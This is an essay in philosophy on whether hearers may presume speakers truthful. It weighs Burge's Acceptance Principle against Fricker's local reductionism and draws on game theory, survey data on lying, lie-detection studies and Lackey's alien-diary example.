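An argument that uses a word in only one sense cannot equivocate on it, so if Burge is right about his own usage, the charge fails. The person arguing about the prisoner could give the same answer, insisting that by "free" he had always meant "at liberty to go where one likes". That would clear him of equivocation, but he would then have to explain why having an empty afternoon puts a prisoner at liberty to go where he likes.

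Batoon thinks that Burge's reply is a good start but incomplete. Burge explains which sense he prefers but gives no evidence that he was using it in 1993. Fricker could also say that her phrase about the disinterested speaker, which she uses only when summing up, was a quick caricature, and that her point holds for whatever richer sense Burge has in mind.

Batoon therefore looks for the evidence in the 1993 paper. Fricker cites page 472 when she sets out the second stage, but on pages 470 and 471 Burge has already written that "if something is a rational source, it is a prima facie source of truth", and has explained this by saying that reasons and rationality must be guides to truth. Batoon argues that this cannot be the Bayesian sense of rationality, because a person can be Bayesian-rational or guided to truth without being both. The conspiracy theorist meets the Bayesian standards without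 being guided to truth. Conversely, a job applicant might be completely certain that she will get a post when her evidence makes it only fairly likely. If she gets it, her belief was true, but she held it more strongly than the Bayesian rule allows. Batoon concludes that Burge had a truth-directed sense in mind from the start, and that there is no gap between the second stage and the third.

This is persuasive as a reading of Burge. Fricker had to speculate about how he could have missed such a simple slip. Batoon reports her as suggesting that he was giving an "explanatory" justification, meant to reassure people who already accept the Principle, rather than a "suasive" one, which would have to persuade a sceptic without assuming anything the sceptic doubts. If Batoon is right, Burge made no such slip. But an explanatory justification still needs true premises, so Burge has to show that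 intelligible speakers are rational in his sense.

### What is left of the objection

Batoon remarks that "gap" is a more accurate word than "equivocation" for what Fricker found. Burge can answer a charge of equivocation by showing that he used his words consistently, but consistent usage does not close a gap in an argument. If "rational" means thinly rational, Davidson's reasons support the second stage, but the third does not follow. If it means something truth-directed, the third stage follows much more easily, but Davidson's reasons no longer support the second, because they showed only that a being's beliefs and desires must fit together and fit what it does.

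The examples that help to clear Burge of equivocation also illustrate this problem. The conspiracy theorist has beliefs and can explain them clearly. If he is not guided to truth, then someone can speak intelligibly without being rational in the truth-directed sense, or at least without living up to that standard. Burge holds that beliefs have the function of being true, so he can reply that the man's reason is failing to perform its function. That is a reasonable view of belief, and it gives Burge some answer on competence, subject to the doubts about perception.

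Sincerity is more difficult, because the passage that Batoon relies on is about reasons for belief. The dishonest seller can satisfy everything in it. He examined the gearbox, weighed what he found and correctly concluded that it was faulty, so his reason guided him to the truth, but he told the buyer something else. Burge needs the further claim that one of reason's functions is to present truth regardless of the reasoner's own interests in order to count the seller as less than fully rational. He makes that claim on page 475, after the page that Fricker cites for the second stage, so the order of the pages does not show that "rational" already had this meaning when he introduced the term.

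Whether Burge meant this all along matters less than whether it is true of every intelligible speaker. We can imagine Martians who are scrupulously honest with one another but tell outsiders whatever benefits them most. They have learned English from our broadcasts, and we understand them perfectly. Their beliefs are mostly true and their plans usually succeed. They have always treated outsiders this way, so they lie to us under the same conditions in which they learned to deal with strangers. On the thin account, nothing is wrong with their reasoning. Burge has to say that their reasoning is faulty, and that it would be faulty even if every Martian who ever lived had behaved this way.

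## Looking for another ground: incentives, social norms and interpretation

Someone who doubts that honesty belongs to the nature of reason can still believe that speakers are mostly truthful and explain their truthfulness in another way. Thin rationality leaves a speaker's aims open, so the explanation has to add something to it. Perhaps speakers gain by being honest, or have learned to value honesty for its own sake. Perhaps nobody could understand a community that mostly said false things. Burge needs an explanation that holds of any rational speaker, but his critics usually think that the only ones available hold just of speakers in certain communities.

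### Repeated dealings

The man with the faulty gearbox risked only a penalty, so lying paid him whenever the chance of detection was below 0.5. Suppose he also expects to sell the same buyer parts and repairs, and that this trade is worth 300 to him in every later year. People usually value later money less than money now. With a discount factor of 0.8, he values 300 next year at 240 today, 300 the year after at 192, and so on. The whole stream is worth

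300 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 300 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1,200.

If the buyer would stop trading with him on discovering the lie, getting caught would cost him 3,200. His expected gain from lying is then 1,000 − 3,200*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, so he profits from lying only when *p* is below 0.3125.

The prospect of future trade therefore makes him honest in some cases where he would have lied, but not in the original one, where the detection chance is 0.2 and he still gains 360 by lying. To deter him at those odds, the trade would have to be worth 3,000 to him. It would be worth that much if it brought in 750 a year, or if he were more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.91. The effect also fades as the relationship approaches a known end. With one year's trade left, he has only 240 to lose, and lying pays again up to a detection chance of about 0.45.

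This reasoning applies to anything that is thinly rational and has the same prospects. It could even explain why the Martians are honest with one another but lie to outsiders, since they may expect to deal with other Martians for the rest of their lives and with each outsider only once. But a hearer who knows only that a speaker is rational does not know whether the speaker expects to meet him again, how much she cares about the future or how easily he could discover that she had lied. The stranger from Spokane will probably never see her questioner again.

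Strangers may have a different incentive. In *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), by Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, Graham describes a mechanism Philip Pettit proposed in 1995. Most people want others to think well of them. Someone who visibly relies on a stranger shows that he thinks she is reliable, or that he will think so if she helps him, and this gives her a motive to help. Pettit calls it "a sort of bootstraps operation", because taking the risk of relying on her makes her more likely to help.

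This is plausible as psychology, but a person who wants someone's good opinion only has to seem honest. A lie that nobody ever uncovers earns that opinion just as well as the truth. The seller would treat the buyer's contempt as one more bad consequence of getting caught, and he would disregard it if he were sure of getting away with the lie.

### When interests diverge

Often a speaker faces no penalty for saying whatever she likes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a hearer can still learn in that situation. In their model, a better-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. They found that in every equilibrium, where neither party could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains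 the truth.

Suppose a car's condition can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows it. The buyer wants his estimate to be as accurate as possible. The seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high, but no higher, because a bigger exaggeration would bring the buyer back to complain. If buyers took exact figures at face value, a seller whose car rated 50 would say 60. Buyers would learn to subtract 10, sellers would then add 20, and the figures would soon be uninformative.

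Buyers can still rely on two rough grades, however. Suppose sellers call a car "poor" if it rates below 30 and "good" otherwise. A buyer who hears "poor" estimates 15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "good" estimates 65. A seller whose car rates exactly 30 wants the buyer to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. Sellers with worse cars do better by saying "poor", and those with better cars do better by saying "good", so nobody gains by using the wrong word.

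The table gives the most informative equilibrium for different conflicts of interest. The buyer's typical error is the square root of his average squared error.

| How much too high the seller wants the estimate | Number of grades that can survive | Buyer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figures | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 29 |

With only one grade, the buyer learns nothing. In the middle rows, the sellers are truthful, in that they use each word as buyers understand it, but they are vague, and they become vaguer as the conflict grows.

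Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals. They may not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender says anything at all and the receiver ignores it. Even people with identical interests can get stuck there if they have no shared way of using words. So common interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it.

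The mathematics would also apply to Martians, but we would have to find out which row of the table describes a Martian's dealings with us. The buyer needs the same information about the seller, because he cannot interpret "good" correctly without some idea of how far the seller's interests differ from his own. Burge's presumption was supposed to work without such information.

### Trust and the norm of telling the truth

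Faulkner's problem of cooperation is a conflict of this kind. Hearers want the truth, while speakers want to be believed, and he thinks this conflict is built into communication. Since any assertion has many possible explanations, he concludes that a hearer always needs some reason to think that a given assertion is meant to inform.

Faulkner compares the hearer's position to an experiment called the Trust Game. An experimenter gives one player £10, and she can keep it or pass any part of it to a second player. The experimenter quadruples whatever she passes on, so if she keeps £6, the second player gets £16. The second player can then send some back or keep it all. If both care only about money, the second player will send nothing back and the first, foreseeing this, will pass nothing on. Yet many first players pass money on, and some second players return part of it, even when the two will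 never play again. In his version for testimony, the hearer starts with no opinion instead of £10, and risks ending up with a false belief.

Katherine Hawley doubts the comparison in the symposium. In conversation, she says, the speaker moves first and in effect asks for the hearer's belief, whereas nobody in the Trust Game has asked for or promised anything. Also, a player who never takes a risk still goes home with £10 each time, but someone who never believed anyone would have very few beliefs. She suggests that both differences might favour a default entitlement. Faulkner replies that liars volunteer assertions too, and that having no opinion is still better than having a false one. Since a hearer can believe some speakers and not others, Hawley's correct point that refusing all testimony would be a terrible policy doesn't show that believing all of it is a good one.

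Faulkner bases his own solution on a distinction between two kinds of trust. I trust you *predictively* to do something if I depend on you to do it and believe that you will. I trust you *affectively* to do it if I depend on you to do it and expect it of you, meaning that I think my dependence ought to move you. A traveller who trusts a passer-by affectively presumes that his need for the truth will move her to tell it. Faulkner holds that this presumption makes it reasonable for the traveller to believe her.

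According to Faulkner, she does what he expects of her because both have internalised a social norm of telling the truth informatively. A social norm here is a regularity in people's behaviour that they approve of and follow partly for that reason. People who have internalised a norm want to comply for its own sake and feel guilty when they fail. The second car seller, who would give up 800 to avoid deceiving a buyer, has internalised the norm of telling the truth. Her community has given her different aims from the first seller's, and given those aims, thin rationality leads her to tell the truth.

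Graham supports this kind of explanation with another experiment, the Ultimatum Game. A proposer suggests how to divide, say, $100, and if the responder refuses the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept $1, so a proposer who cared only about money would offer no more. But proposers offer about $40 on average, though the average varies between cultures, and responders often reject much smaller offers. The usual explanation is that people have internalised norms of fair division. These results show that norms can override narrow self-interest between strangers, but the game concerns money, and we need separate evidence that a norm of truthfulness works in the same way.

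Graham accepts the appeal to norms but argues that it makes the hearer's trust unnecessary. If the passer-by already values telling the truth, she will tell it to a traveller who expects nothing of her. Parents tell toddlers the truth because they care about them, even though toddlers are too young to think about what their parents owe them. If the norm makes speakers reliable, he asks, why isn't that enough to entitle hearers to believe them?

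In a 2010 paper on comprehension, he also considers the hearer's side, arguing that the human capacity to understand and accept what others say has the function of producing true beliefs, much as perception does. The norm helps explain how the capacity can perform that function, since it would often fail if speakers had no interest in informing anyone.

Faulkner is not convinced by the example of children. He says there is no clear age at which a child gains knowledge, in a demanding sense, from testimony but has no reason to believe that testimony. He cites the psychologist Paul Harris, who argues that young children do not systematically confuse fiction with fact and have trouble accepting statements that clash with what they already believe.

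His other, more relevant reply is that a norm of truthfulness holds only "in this vicinity or for people like us", whereas the problem of cooperation is universal. An entitlement that depended on such a norm would be an entitlement "in name only", because it would be an argument from the empirical premise that speakers of a certain type tend to be reliable.

In *On the Rationality of our Response to Testimony* (2002), Faulkner had earlier described how such arguments might work. He claims that people learn from experience which kinds of testimony to believe, and that these background beliefs explain what Burge calls a presumption. A patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without making any inference. But if he learns that the doctor faked his qualifications, he stops believing it, which Faulkner takes to show that his belief in the qualifications was part of his reason all along. This does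 not follow. A defender of default entitlement would call the discovery a defeater, which can remove a warrant that never depended on reasons. For example, someone who learns that the lighting is strange may stop believing that a wall is red, even though she had never formed a view about the lighting.

The same point weakens the charge that Graham's entitlement exists in name only. On his account, a hearer's entitlement can depend on speakers' reliability without the hearer using that reliability as a premise. But Graham and Faulkner agree that the reliability comes from a contingent feature of human communities, which Burge denies in his rational-basis claim.

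The familiar examples may also make the presumption look more general than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires of its core cases, among other conditions, that "the norm of truthfulness holds" and that the main purpose is to inform. A reader who finds it obvious that we may believe the stranger from Spokane may therefore be relying on that norm without noticing. The deceitful Martians could have a norm of truthfulness as strict as ours that covers only Martians.

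### Giving one's word

According to the assurance view, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend in different versions, Faulkner and Graham both overlook what is distinctive about telling. Hinchman compares three warnings. In the first, you come across a sign that says there is danger further down the path. In the second, you overhear a man talking about the danger, but not to you. In the third, the man turns, looks you in the eye and tells you. Hinchman thinks the man invites your trust only in the last case. There he presents himself as responsive to what you need to know before you can stop wondering about the path and act. Moran emphasizes the speaker's responsibility. By telling you something, she makes herself answerable for its truth and so offers you a reason to believe it.

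This describes well what people do when they tell each other things, and it explains why a hearer who discovers a lie feels wronged as well as misinformed. But the man with the faulty gearbox can give the buyer the same assurance. It gives the buyer a right to complain later, but it makes the gearbox more likely to be sound only if the seller minds being answerable for a falsehood or someone will hold him to account, so the argument again depends on norms and incentives. Faulkner, who is sympathetic to the view, adds that it seems to fit only face-to-face conversation, while much of what people learn from others comes from books and strangers' reports.

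Hinchman partly accepts this. He thinks the speaker's reliability has to be real for the reason to be a good one, and he grants that people may be unable to sustain the practice of inviting trust rationally. But he also suggests an argument that would apply to any thinker. Someone who makes up her mind has to rely on her own earlier judgements, and if people could not be worthy of one another's trust, it is hard to see how they could be worthy of their own. A Martian that plans ahead does have to trust its own conclusions from the day before. But it usually wants the same things as it did then, so it has little reason to deceive itself, even though it may have plenty of reason to deceive us.

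### Could most reports be false?

Tony Coady, who gave reductionism its name, offers an argument that would not depend on anyone's aims or upbringing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it alongside Burge's as an a priori reason supporting beliefs from testimony. Coady's argument builds on Davidson's work on how we could interpret speakers of an unknown language. Coady also imagines Martians, and asks whether we could discover a community of them whose reports had no tendency to match the facts. He argues that we could not, because we would have no grounds for thinking we had understood their reports correctly.

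Suppose we keep hearing Martians say "zub". If they say it on 95% of wet days and 5% of dry ones, we have good evidence that it means "it is raining". If they say it just as often on dry days, we have no reason to connect it with rain, and we may wonder whether it is a report at all. If they say it almost exclusively on dry days, we will translate it as "it is dry", which makes them truthful, rather than conclude that they always lie about rain. A Martian child learning the language would have the same evidence. So it seems that nobody could translate or learn a language in which most reports were false.

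If this is right, it applies to every community whose speech we can understand, as Burge wanted, and it doesn't require speakers to be disinterested. But it doesn't give a hearer all he needs, because it is about reports in general and he has to decide whether to believe a particular one. The man selling the car may say 49 true things about it, such as that it is blue and that the radio works, and one false thing, about the gearbox. A hearer could learn what his words mean from these statements and still be misled about the gearbox.

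Falsehoods can also cluster where hearers cannot check, which is where testimony is most useful. Speakers could give "rain" and "gearbox" their meanings by using the words truthfully when rain and gearboxes are in view, and still lie freely about what is out of sight.

The Martians who lie only to outsiders are another problem for using Coady's argument against Fricker. They tell each other the truth in Martian, so their own language can be learned, but they speak to us in English, which gets its meaning from how we use it. Coady's argument shows at most that some community had to be mostly truthful for a speaker's words to mean what they do, and that community may be ours. An interpreter also has to rely on her own beliefs to judge which reports are true, so she can be sure only that she and the Martians mostly agree. She would need a further argument to get from agreement to truth.

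*Beyond words* (2007) finds a closer connection between understanding and trust. Speakers rarely mean exactly what they say, so a hearer has to do more than decode the words. If you ask the stranger whether you can drive to Seattle tonight and she answers that there is snow on the pass, you take her to mean that you probably can't. You reach that interpretation by supposing that she is trying to answer relevantly and truthfully. The paper argues that the way we ordinarily understand each other shows how deeply we are committed to treating testimony as reliable, and that we may have to start from that commitment before we can ask whether to believe what we are told.

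That may be true of communication as a whole. But to work out what a speaker means in a particular case, a listener can suppose that he is being helpful, and then drop the supposition. When the seller says that he has driven to Spokane and back every month this year, the buyer understands him to mean that the gearbox works, but can still ask for a test drive.

### How often people lie

If a norm of truthfulness is widespread, people should not lie very often. Researchers have mostly tried to test this by asking people about their own lying. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues had 77 college students and 70 members of the local community keep diaries. The students reported about two lies a day and the community members about one.

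These groups were small and did not represent the population. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, therefore put the question to 1,000 American adults through a commercial internet panel, which weighted the answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and region. The survey also covered packaged meals, cat litter and water softeners. It defined a lie as any intentional attempt to mislead someone, including small lies, half-truths and lies told to protect others. Respondents then reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, with separate boxes for family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, and for lies told face to face or by other means.

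The average was 1.65 lies, after the researchers excluded one person who had reported 134. But almost 60% reported no lies, while 5.3% of the sample told half of the lies and the top 1% told nearly a quarter. Serota and colleagues found a similar, though less extreme, pattern when they reanalysed the 1996 student diaries. They also gave the survey to 225 students, who averaged 2.34 lies. Only 28.9% of the students reported none, and 92% had lied at some point in the past week, so a person who reports no lies on one day may still lie on others.

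Later studies have mostly confirmed that a few people tell a large share of the lies. Levine, in *A Few Prolific Liars*, mentions a 2015 replication by Debey and others. The proportion of days without lies varies more. The Psychologist reports a British survey with an average of just over two lies a day, in which only 24.4% said they told none on a typical day. Serota classes people as "prolific" rather than "everyday" liars if they tell more than two lies a day in the United States, or more than four in Britain, according to Oakland University, where he works. Serota (2021) calls the uneven distribution exceptionally robust, but notes that earlier studies looked at people once or over a short period, so they could not show whether the same people lie a lot week after week or whether different people have bad days.

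All of these figures come from asking people how much they lie. People generally prefer to seem honest, so they probably report too few lies. The students said that others had told them 2.79 lies in the past day, significantly more than the 2.34 they admitted to telling, and they could count only the lies they had noticed or suspected. In defence of the method, Serota and Levine (2014) cite a study by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere that found a correlation between self-reported lying and other measures of lying. This supports using self-reports to compare how much different people lie, but it gives less support to the totals, since the correlation could be just as strong if everyone reported half their lies.

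The surveys also count lies but not all assertions. If a person makes 200 assertions a day, a number chosen only for illustration, then 1.65 lies is less than 1% of them. That would support the view that Americans are reliably sincere, even if they told several times as many lies as they admitted. It would not show whether they are also competent, because an honest mistake is not a lie. It also would not explain their sincerity, which might come from an internalised norm, fear of getting caught, or finding the truth easier to remember.

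A low overall rate of lying is also compatible with a high rate in the situations where a hearer most needs the truth. Serota and colleagues mention evidence that people consider lying only when the truth would cause them a problem, and they cite an estimate that between 28% and 75% of job interviews include a lie. Someone buying a used car is probably closer to the interviewer's position than to that of the man who asked where the stranger grew up. In the survey, people reported fewer lies to strangers than to family and friends, but this may be because they talked to strangers less.

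Serota and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold in other cultures, or for children or criminals. A traveller who relied on the American average in another country would be guessing, and the average would be useless to him on Mars.

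## Deciding whom to believe without the presumption

A man buying a car can watch the seller, ask questions and think about what the seller has to gain. He doesn't have to rely on a national average to decide whether the seller is lying. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, argues that ordinary adults know enough about people to assess speakers this way, and so can learn from others without presuming them truthful. She wrote the paper, which is about how a sensible hearer behaves, twelve years before she accused Burge of equivocating on "rational".

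### The right that Fricker rejects

Her target is what she calls a presumptive right to trust. According to this thesis, a hearer may assume on any occasion, without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. Fricker finds the thesis in the Nyaya school of classical Indian philosophy, and she calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She sets out one of the main arguments for it:

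1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. In general, a hearer cannot independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to trust speakers without confirmation.
4. So they have that right.

Fricker accepts the first step and denies the second. She thinks the second looks plausible only because philosophers have misunderstood what a hearer needs to confirm. They imagine that he must show that testimony in general is reliable without using anything he has learned from others. Fricker agrees that this is hopeless, since everyone acquires a language and a picture of the world by believing adults. But a hearer deciding whether to believe one speaker has a much smaller task. Suppose a man asks a colleague whether the post has arrived. He knows that she has just walked past the mailroom and has no reason to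 mislead him. He probably learned what a mailroom is from other people, but he isn't relying on her word for it, so he can use that knowledge to assess her without arguing in a circle.

Philosophers call Fricker's position local reductionism, and the more ambitious project global reductionism. She argues that even if most testimony is true, that would not settle whether to believe a particular claim. A buyer may still have good reason to doubt what this seller says about this gearbox, and someone who is wrong about most things can still be relied on to know what she had for breakfast.

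Fricker's direct case against the presumptive right is brief. Everyone who speaks a language knows that people lie and make honest mistakes, and that false statements are common on some subjects. She says that if a significant percentage of things of some kind lack a feature, we should not infer that one of them has it merely because it is of that kind. Whether this counts against the presumption depends on what percentage is significant. If 2% of statements about home towns were false, it would be reasonable to believe them all. The argument works better against a right that covers statements about home towns, gearboxes and investment tips alike. Burge could also reply that an entitlement is not an inference from how often people tell the truth.

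### What a hearer monitors

Fricker defines a speaker as trustworthy about a particular statement if she makes it sincerely and is competent on the matter. She is competent if the statement would be true were she to assert it sincerely on that occasion. Because a speaker can be sincere in one statement and not in another, a hearer may be able to tell that a notorious liar is being honest this time.

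Fricker wants trustworthiness to be a fact about the speaker, so that a hearer's reasons for trusting her are separate from any other evidence he has about her claim. If a reliable friend reports a flying saucer, the hearer can then weigh her reliability against the unlikelihood of flying saucers. A simpler definition, on which a speaker is trustworthy if what she says is true whenever she says it, would not keep these separate. If you can see that it is raining, you know that your neighbour will be right if he says so, but you have learned nothing about him.

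The hearer's main task is to work out why the speaker said what she did. Fricker prefers this to counting how often the speaker has been right before. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that had been fed every day and so expected food on the day its feeder wrung its neck. Fricker remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had worked out why its feeder was feeding it.

None of this requires an investigation. The hearer has to be disposed to use what he knows about people and to stay alert throughout the conversation, so that he would notice and respond to any signs of untrustworthiness. Most of this happens unconsciously. He may be able to say only that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal", or that he didn't like the look of the speaker. Fricker accepts such answers, but she requires him to know that he can tell whether a speaker is trustworthy, even if he doesn't know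 how.

A hearer who is monitoring the speaker may assume she is sincere unless he notices a sign that she isn't. He may also assume she is competent, but only on subjects people are nearly always right about, such as their names, jobs, recent meals and the familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects he needs specific knowledge of her abilities and circumstances. So he can give the stranger from Spokane the benefit of the doubt about where she grew up, but if she goes on to explain why the city's economy declined, he needs some reason to think she knows.

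Fricker says these defaults differ from the presumption, though they can look alike, because a hearer with a presumptive right doesn't have to pay attention. Two people might both believe the stranger, though only one would have become suspicious if the stranger had hesitated over which state Spokane is in. Only that person meets Fricker's standard. But Burge requires hearers to be functioning normally, and a normal hearer may well notice that kind of hesitation, so he and Fricker may disagree about fewer cases than it seems.

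They disagree more clearly about why the defaults are reasonable. Fricker thinks they are reasonable because nearly everyone who seems sincere is sincere and people are nearly always right about everyday matters. She regards these as contingent facts about a community. She grants that a language would decline or change its meanings if people lied enough, but she thinks it needs quite little honesty. A language could therefore thrive in a place where strangers deserved much less trust.

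### Can hearers tell when someone is lying?

Fricker says that few people are expert at deception and that a liar's manner very often gives him away. Psychologists have tested this extensively, and *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to distinguish truths from lies in real time without special aids or training. On average they classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly. When half of the statements are lies, that is an overall accuracy of 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

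The judges also leaned towards believing people. With equal numbers of truths and lies, these rates mean that they called 57% of the statements honest. Someone who called a random 57% of the statements honest would be right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies, so attending to the speakers improved each rate by only four percentage points.

Demeanour helps even less when most people are honest. Suppose a hearer encounters 1,000 statements, of which 900 are honest and 100 are lies. At the average rates, he will judge 549 of the honest statements and 53 of the lies to be honest. The probability that a statement is honest if it seems honest to him is therefore 549 ÷ 602, or about 91%, compared with 90% before he looked at the speaker. He will judge the other 398 statements to be lies, though 351 of them are honest.

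Kourken Michaelian (2010) uses research of this kind in *In Defence of Gullibility* to argue that monitoring is no more reliable than blind trust, so it cannot provide the independent confirmation that Fricker promised. Joseph Shieber (2012) argues in *Against Credibility* that requiring hearers to monitor speakers' credibility is untenable given how people actually interact.

Fricker could reply that she requires only that a hearer would notice any signs of lying. If liars give few signs, the judges may have been alert enough. But the requirement would then be nearly useless, because watching speakers closely would hardly make a hearer safer. Fricker also wanted the hearer to know that he can tell when someone is lying, and the findings undermine that claim. He would do better to say that people rarely lie about this sort of thing.

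A more promising reply is that monitoring involves more than demeanour. The judges in these studies often saw strangers only briefly and knew little about their motives. For *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. The students had mostly relied on other people's information, physical evidence or a confession, and they had often found out well after the lie was told. This suggests that background knowledge is more useful than noticing nervousness, although much of the useful evidence arrives too late to help a hearer decide on the spot.

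But he can often recognise a motive immediately. Suppose the speaker has an obvious reason to lie in 200 of the 1,000 conversations, and 80 of the 100 lies occur in those 200. These figures are invented, but they show how much he could learn from noticing a motive.

| Whom the hearer believes | Honest statements believed | Lies believed | Share of believed statements that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
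| Everyone | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Speakers who seem honest | 549 | 53 | 91% |
| Speakers with no obvious motive to lie | 780 | 20 | 97.5% |

A hearer who believes only speakers with no obvious motive to lie accepts fewer lies than one who judges by demeanour, and rejects far fewer truths. The lie-detection studies therefore count against the part of Fricker's account about judging demeanour, but not the part about explaining why people speak. They also don't test whether hearers can judge competence. The buyer may learn a good deal about the seller's competence by asking him when he last had the gearbox inspected, even if the buyer learns nothing from his demeanour.

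A defender of the presumption can use the same table, because an obvious motive to lie is a reason for doubt, and the Acceptance Principle allows for such reasons. That leaves the question of whether hearers have to look out for them. Fricker observes that if they do, there is hardly a presumption at all, because they are already assessing the speaker.

### Children who cannot yet monitor

Malagutti argues that views like Fricker's are too demanding, using the example of a father who tells his small daughter that there is milk in the fridge. The daughter seems justified in believing him even though she can't inquire into his reliability.

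Fricker calls the child's attitude simple trust. A simple truster believes whatever she understands a speaker to assert, and doesn't yet have the idea that the speaker might be wrong or lying. On Fricker's account, knowledge requires that a person be able to defend her belief. The child can't defend her true belief about the milk, so it isn't knowledge. She can't even say "Someone told me so" with full understanding, because she doesn't grasp that what people tell her may be false.

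Fricker asks in a note whether this is unkind to children. Developmental psychologists had told her informally that children learn to lie remarkably early, so the period of simple trust may be short. She also suggests that anyone who finds her view harsh may really be objecting to the idea that knowledge requires justification. That seems right, since someone who thinks a toddler can know by looking that the cat is on the sofa will not expect the toddler to defend that belief either. But then Fricker's verdict on children depends on a demanding theory of knowledge, which a reader can reject while accepting her advice to adults.

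In *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, Graham (2005) reports two standard objections to reductionism. One is that it asks too much of ordinary believers, and the other is that nobody has enough first-hand evidence to support what they have learned from others. Although local reductionism lets the hearer use everything he knows, the second objection is still a problem for it, because much of what he knows about doctors, mailrooms and human motives came from people he believed as a child. Graham argues that if one person's word is not in itself a reason to believe something, neither is another person's word that the first is trustworthy.

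Fricker answers that we have to assess our beliefs from within the system we already have. An adult cannot remove everything she owes to testimony and rebuild from what is left, and Fricker thinks there is no need to try. A new statement is justified if a coherent body of belief supports it, even though simple trust helped form that body.

This is a reasonable description of how adults think, but coherence may not be enough, since parents who told their daughter a consistent set of falsehoods could also leave her with a coherent system. Burge cannot easily use this example against Fricker, because his own account assesses the ability to learn from others partly by the conditions in which a person learned to speak, and it is unclear what entitlement the girl would have. Burge does have a simpler account of ordinary children, on which they are entitled to believe their parents before they can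 say why.

Someone could also combine the two views by giving young children a default entitlement and requiring adults to use what they have since learned. Fricker's complaint about gullibility applies most strongly to adults, who know that people lie. Someone who held the combined view would have to reject her claim that simple trust cannot produce knowledge, but could keep most of what she says about how to treat a car salesman.

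### The alien's diary

Adults almost always have some background knowledge about the people who speak to them. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006), Jennifer Lackey imagines a hearer who has almost none. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. He knows nothing about such aliens or their planet. The book looks like a diary and appears to be in English. Sam reads in the first sentence that tigers have eaten some of the author's people who were exploring Earth, and he believes it. He has no particular reason to doubt it. The book is in fact a diary, the alien does use English, and the sentence is true and comes from a reliable author.

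Lackey thinks that Sam's belief is nevertheless unreasonable. For all he knows, the aliens routinely deceive one another, their diaries are a form of fiction, or their language only looks like English. If she is right, the absence of reasons for doubt does not entitle a hearer to believe. Batoon states the strong version of the presumption as a claim about all beliefs that people form by accepting testimony, so one exception would refute it. Lackey's own view sets one condition for the speaker and another for the hearer. In a passage that Malagutti quotes, she writes that "the speaker condition ensures reliability while the hearer condition ensures rationality".

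Suppose instead that the alien walks up to Sam and tells him about the tigers. Sam would still know nothing about how its people treat strangers. This version answers the possible objection that diaries aren't addressed to anyone, and that Fricker limits testimony to assertions aimed at communication.

Another reply is that Sam does have a reason for doubt, because the author is an alien of an unknown kind. But this reason consists almost entirely of ignorance about the author, and ignorance about the stranger from Spokane does not defeat the presumption in that case.

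If a human hiker, instead of the alien, drops a diary whose first line says that a dog bit her friend last week, most people would think that Sam is entitled to believe it. He has no more evidence about this author than he had about the alien, but he knows what people use diaries for, how often dogs bite and how people generally behave. If that knowledge explains the difference, the default trust that seems natural among humans may also depend on it, as Fricker claims.

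Anti-reductionists can resist this conclusion by saying that the social setting matters even when the hearer has no beliefs about it. Malagutti objects that most anti-reductionist theories, including those of Mona Simion, Sanford Goldberg and Graham, covertly rely on background information, which turns them into forms of reductionism. This is too quick, as was Faulkner's similar charge, because a hearer can benefit from a norm of truthfulness without using it as a premise. But defenders of these theories still have to address Sam's case. On an account like Burge's, a brain in a vat keeps its entitlement, and it would be odd to deny Sam the same.

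Malagutti concludes that Burge has the best answer to Lackey, because Burge's entitlement was never meant to depend on knowledge of human society. Burge can say that Sam is entitled to believe the diary. Graham attributes to Burge a separate principle that gives Sam a right to treat his apparent understanding of the words as genuine, so Sam may take the book to be in English and then believe what is written in it. This is consistent, but the explanation for it is weak. Burge has to show that any rational being's senses are reliable and that any rational being tends to tell the truth, and there are good grounds for doubting both. Without these claims, nothing about aliens would support Sam's entitlement to believe one.

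Graham's 2005 paper offers a more modest option, the weak view, on which understanding an assertion gives a hearer some justification to believe it, but perhaps not enough. On the strong view, it gives enough unless something defeats it. On the weak view, the diary could make it somewhat more reasonable for Sam to believe that tigers ate the explorers, but not reasonable enough. That seems close to right, since he might sensibly look around for tigers before repeating the claim. But the weak view no longer implies that a hearer may believe a speaker he knows nothing about.

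Fricker would have Sam suspend judgement. Her defaults apply only where people are in fact mostly honest and competent, and he can't monitor an alien for nervousness if he doesn't know how aliens show it. But he can still investigate. Suppose he thinks the book is equally likely to be a careful record, in which 95% of the entries are true, or a work of invention, in which half of the entries he can check would be true by chance. He checks five entries about the forest, and all of them are true. The probability of this result is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, if the book is a careful record, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if it is an invention. Sam should now be about 96% confident that it is a careful record.

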